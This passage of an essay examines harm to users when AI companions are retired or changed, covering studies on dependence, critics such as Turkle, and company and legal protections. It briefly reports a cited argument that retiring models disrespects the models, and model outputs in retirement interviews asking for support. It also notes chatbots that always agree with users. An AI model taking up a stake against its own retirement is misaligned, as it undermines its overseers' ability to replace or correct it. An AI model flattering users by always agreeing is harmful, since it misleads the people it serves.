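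The argument against preserving old models is that it can prolong a harmful dependence or keep a less safe system running. OpenAI said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". If the company was right, some of the people who most wanted GPT-4o back were among those most at risk from it.

Some evidence suggests that a break from AI can be good for people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to using AI. They also met more people in person, partly because they asked others for help with tasks they would have given to a chatbot.

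This is only weak evidence for letting go. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 percent of participants, so few were giving up a companion. Participants had also agreed to the break and knew when it would end. Someone who loses an AI partner of two years without warning might withdraw from other people instead of seeking them out.

The two sides are easier to reconcile when the old version is outdated but not dangerous, because letting existing users keep it for a few extra months would do little harm. If the old version is dangerous, the company may have to act immediately, but it can still explain what it changed, hand over the records and help people find support.

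### De Freitas, Turkle and their critics

De Freitas stands between the two camps. He told Boles that he worries less about the attachment than about what a company may do to attached users. In an earlier interview with the Harvard Gazette (2025), he also described a risk unrelated to updates, comparing some users' dependence to an abusive relationship in which they put up with manipulation and may even place the companion's needs above their own.

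If attachment is mostly harmless and careless updates cause much of the damage, then better conduct by companies would solve a large part of the problem. The psychologist Anat Perry gives the best objection in the podcast *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026), where she appeared with De Freitas. She says that chatbots always agree and take the user's side, whereas people also need friends who tell them to get out of bed or to apologise. A companion that never changed could therefore still do harm.

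Companies could train companions to disagree more, but for existing users this would be another change to their companion. A team at Carnegie Mellon University that hopes to detect unhealthy attachments early faces the same difficulty. It is considering interventions such as warning the user and changing how the chatbot responds (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). If the chatbot responds less warmly to someone because they have become attached, that person may experience the safeguard as a loss.

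Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, objects to the relationship itself. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026), an interview about her book *Artificial Intimacy*, she calls the use of the first person "the original sin of chatbots". A chatbot that says "I" seems to offer connection, but Turkle says there is nobody there to care whether the user cooks pasta or dies by suicide. She also argues that technology companies sell chatbots as a cure for loneliness that technology made worse, while governments cut funding for therapy and social support.

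Turkle's objection also applies to some of the remedies, because they can make a chatbot seem more like a person. Anthropic interviews its models before retiring them, and it gave Opus 3 a newsletter for weekly essays after the model's output in one of these interviews expressed an interest in sharing its "musings". The Decoder criticised the practice in the headline *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Anthropic does this partly because it is uncertain whether its models have moral status. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) goes further and argues that retiring models disrespects the models themselves, an argument that would apply even if no user had ever grown attached to one.

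The best reply to Turkle is that many users already know what she wants to tell them. The Soulmate users whom Jaime Banks studied did not think their companion was a real person, so they were not deceived in any simple sense, and their comfort did not depend on the chatbot caring about them. Many had experienced loss or isolation, or identified as autistic, and Scientific American reports that they found the companion a more satisfying friend than the people they had met.

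This answers the charge of deceit better than it answers the political argument. A man can know that his companion is software and still stop calling his sister, and user satisfaction doesn't justify closing a counselling service. But Turkle's objection is mainly a reason not to create these attachments, and it doesn't entitle companies to break existing ones carelessly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues thank Turkle for her advice on their project, and in their farewell ritual users are told both that the companion was meaningful and that it was not real.

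### Company promises and the law

Most of the protections described so far are voluntary, so companies can revise them. Altman promised "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o, but users got 15 days. Anthropic's commitments are more specific but give attached users little to rely on, because the company guarantees that it will preserve the weights but not that anyone outside it will be able to use them. In a pilot interview that Kellogg quotes, Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced a request for more support and guidance for users who value a particular model. Anthropic's notices to developers offer a different kind of help, recommending a replacement model and linking to migration guides.

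California and New York have both passed laws on AI companions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call California's law, SB 243, a promising first step and say that lawmakers should extend such rules to the way companions end, which implies that SB 243 does not address the harm of an ending. Under either law, a company could comply fully and still remove Wren overnight, unless the law requires notice, an export or help with the transition.

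Safety rules can even cause the losses they fail to cover, as happened when companions were removed in China. The Chinese measures do at least require companies to announce the end of a service.

A law on how companies end AI companions would have to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, because a law limited to apps sold for companionship would leave out most of the people affected.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which changes require notice. If every update did, companies would be slower to fix dangerous behaviour, and users would soon ignore the notices. A law limited to shutdowns or retirements would not cover what happened to Replika, where the app stayed open but the companions turned cold. A reasonable compromise would cover changes a company can identify in advance, such as withdrawing a model, deleting stored memories or banning a kind of conversation it used to allow.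 Gradual shifts in tone would be much harder to regulate, because engineers may not notice them before users do.
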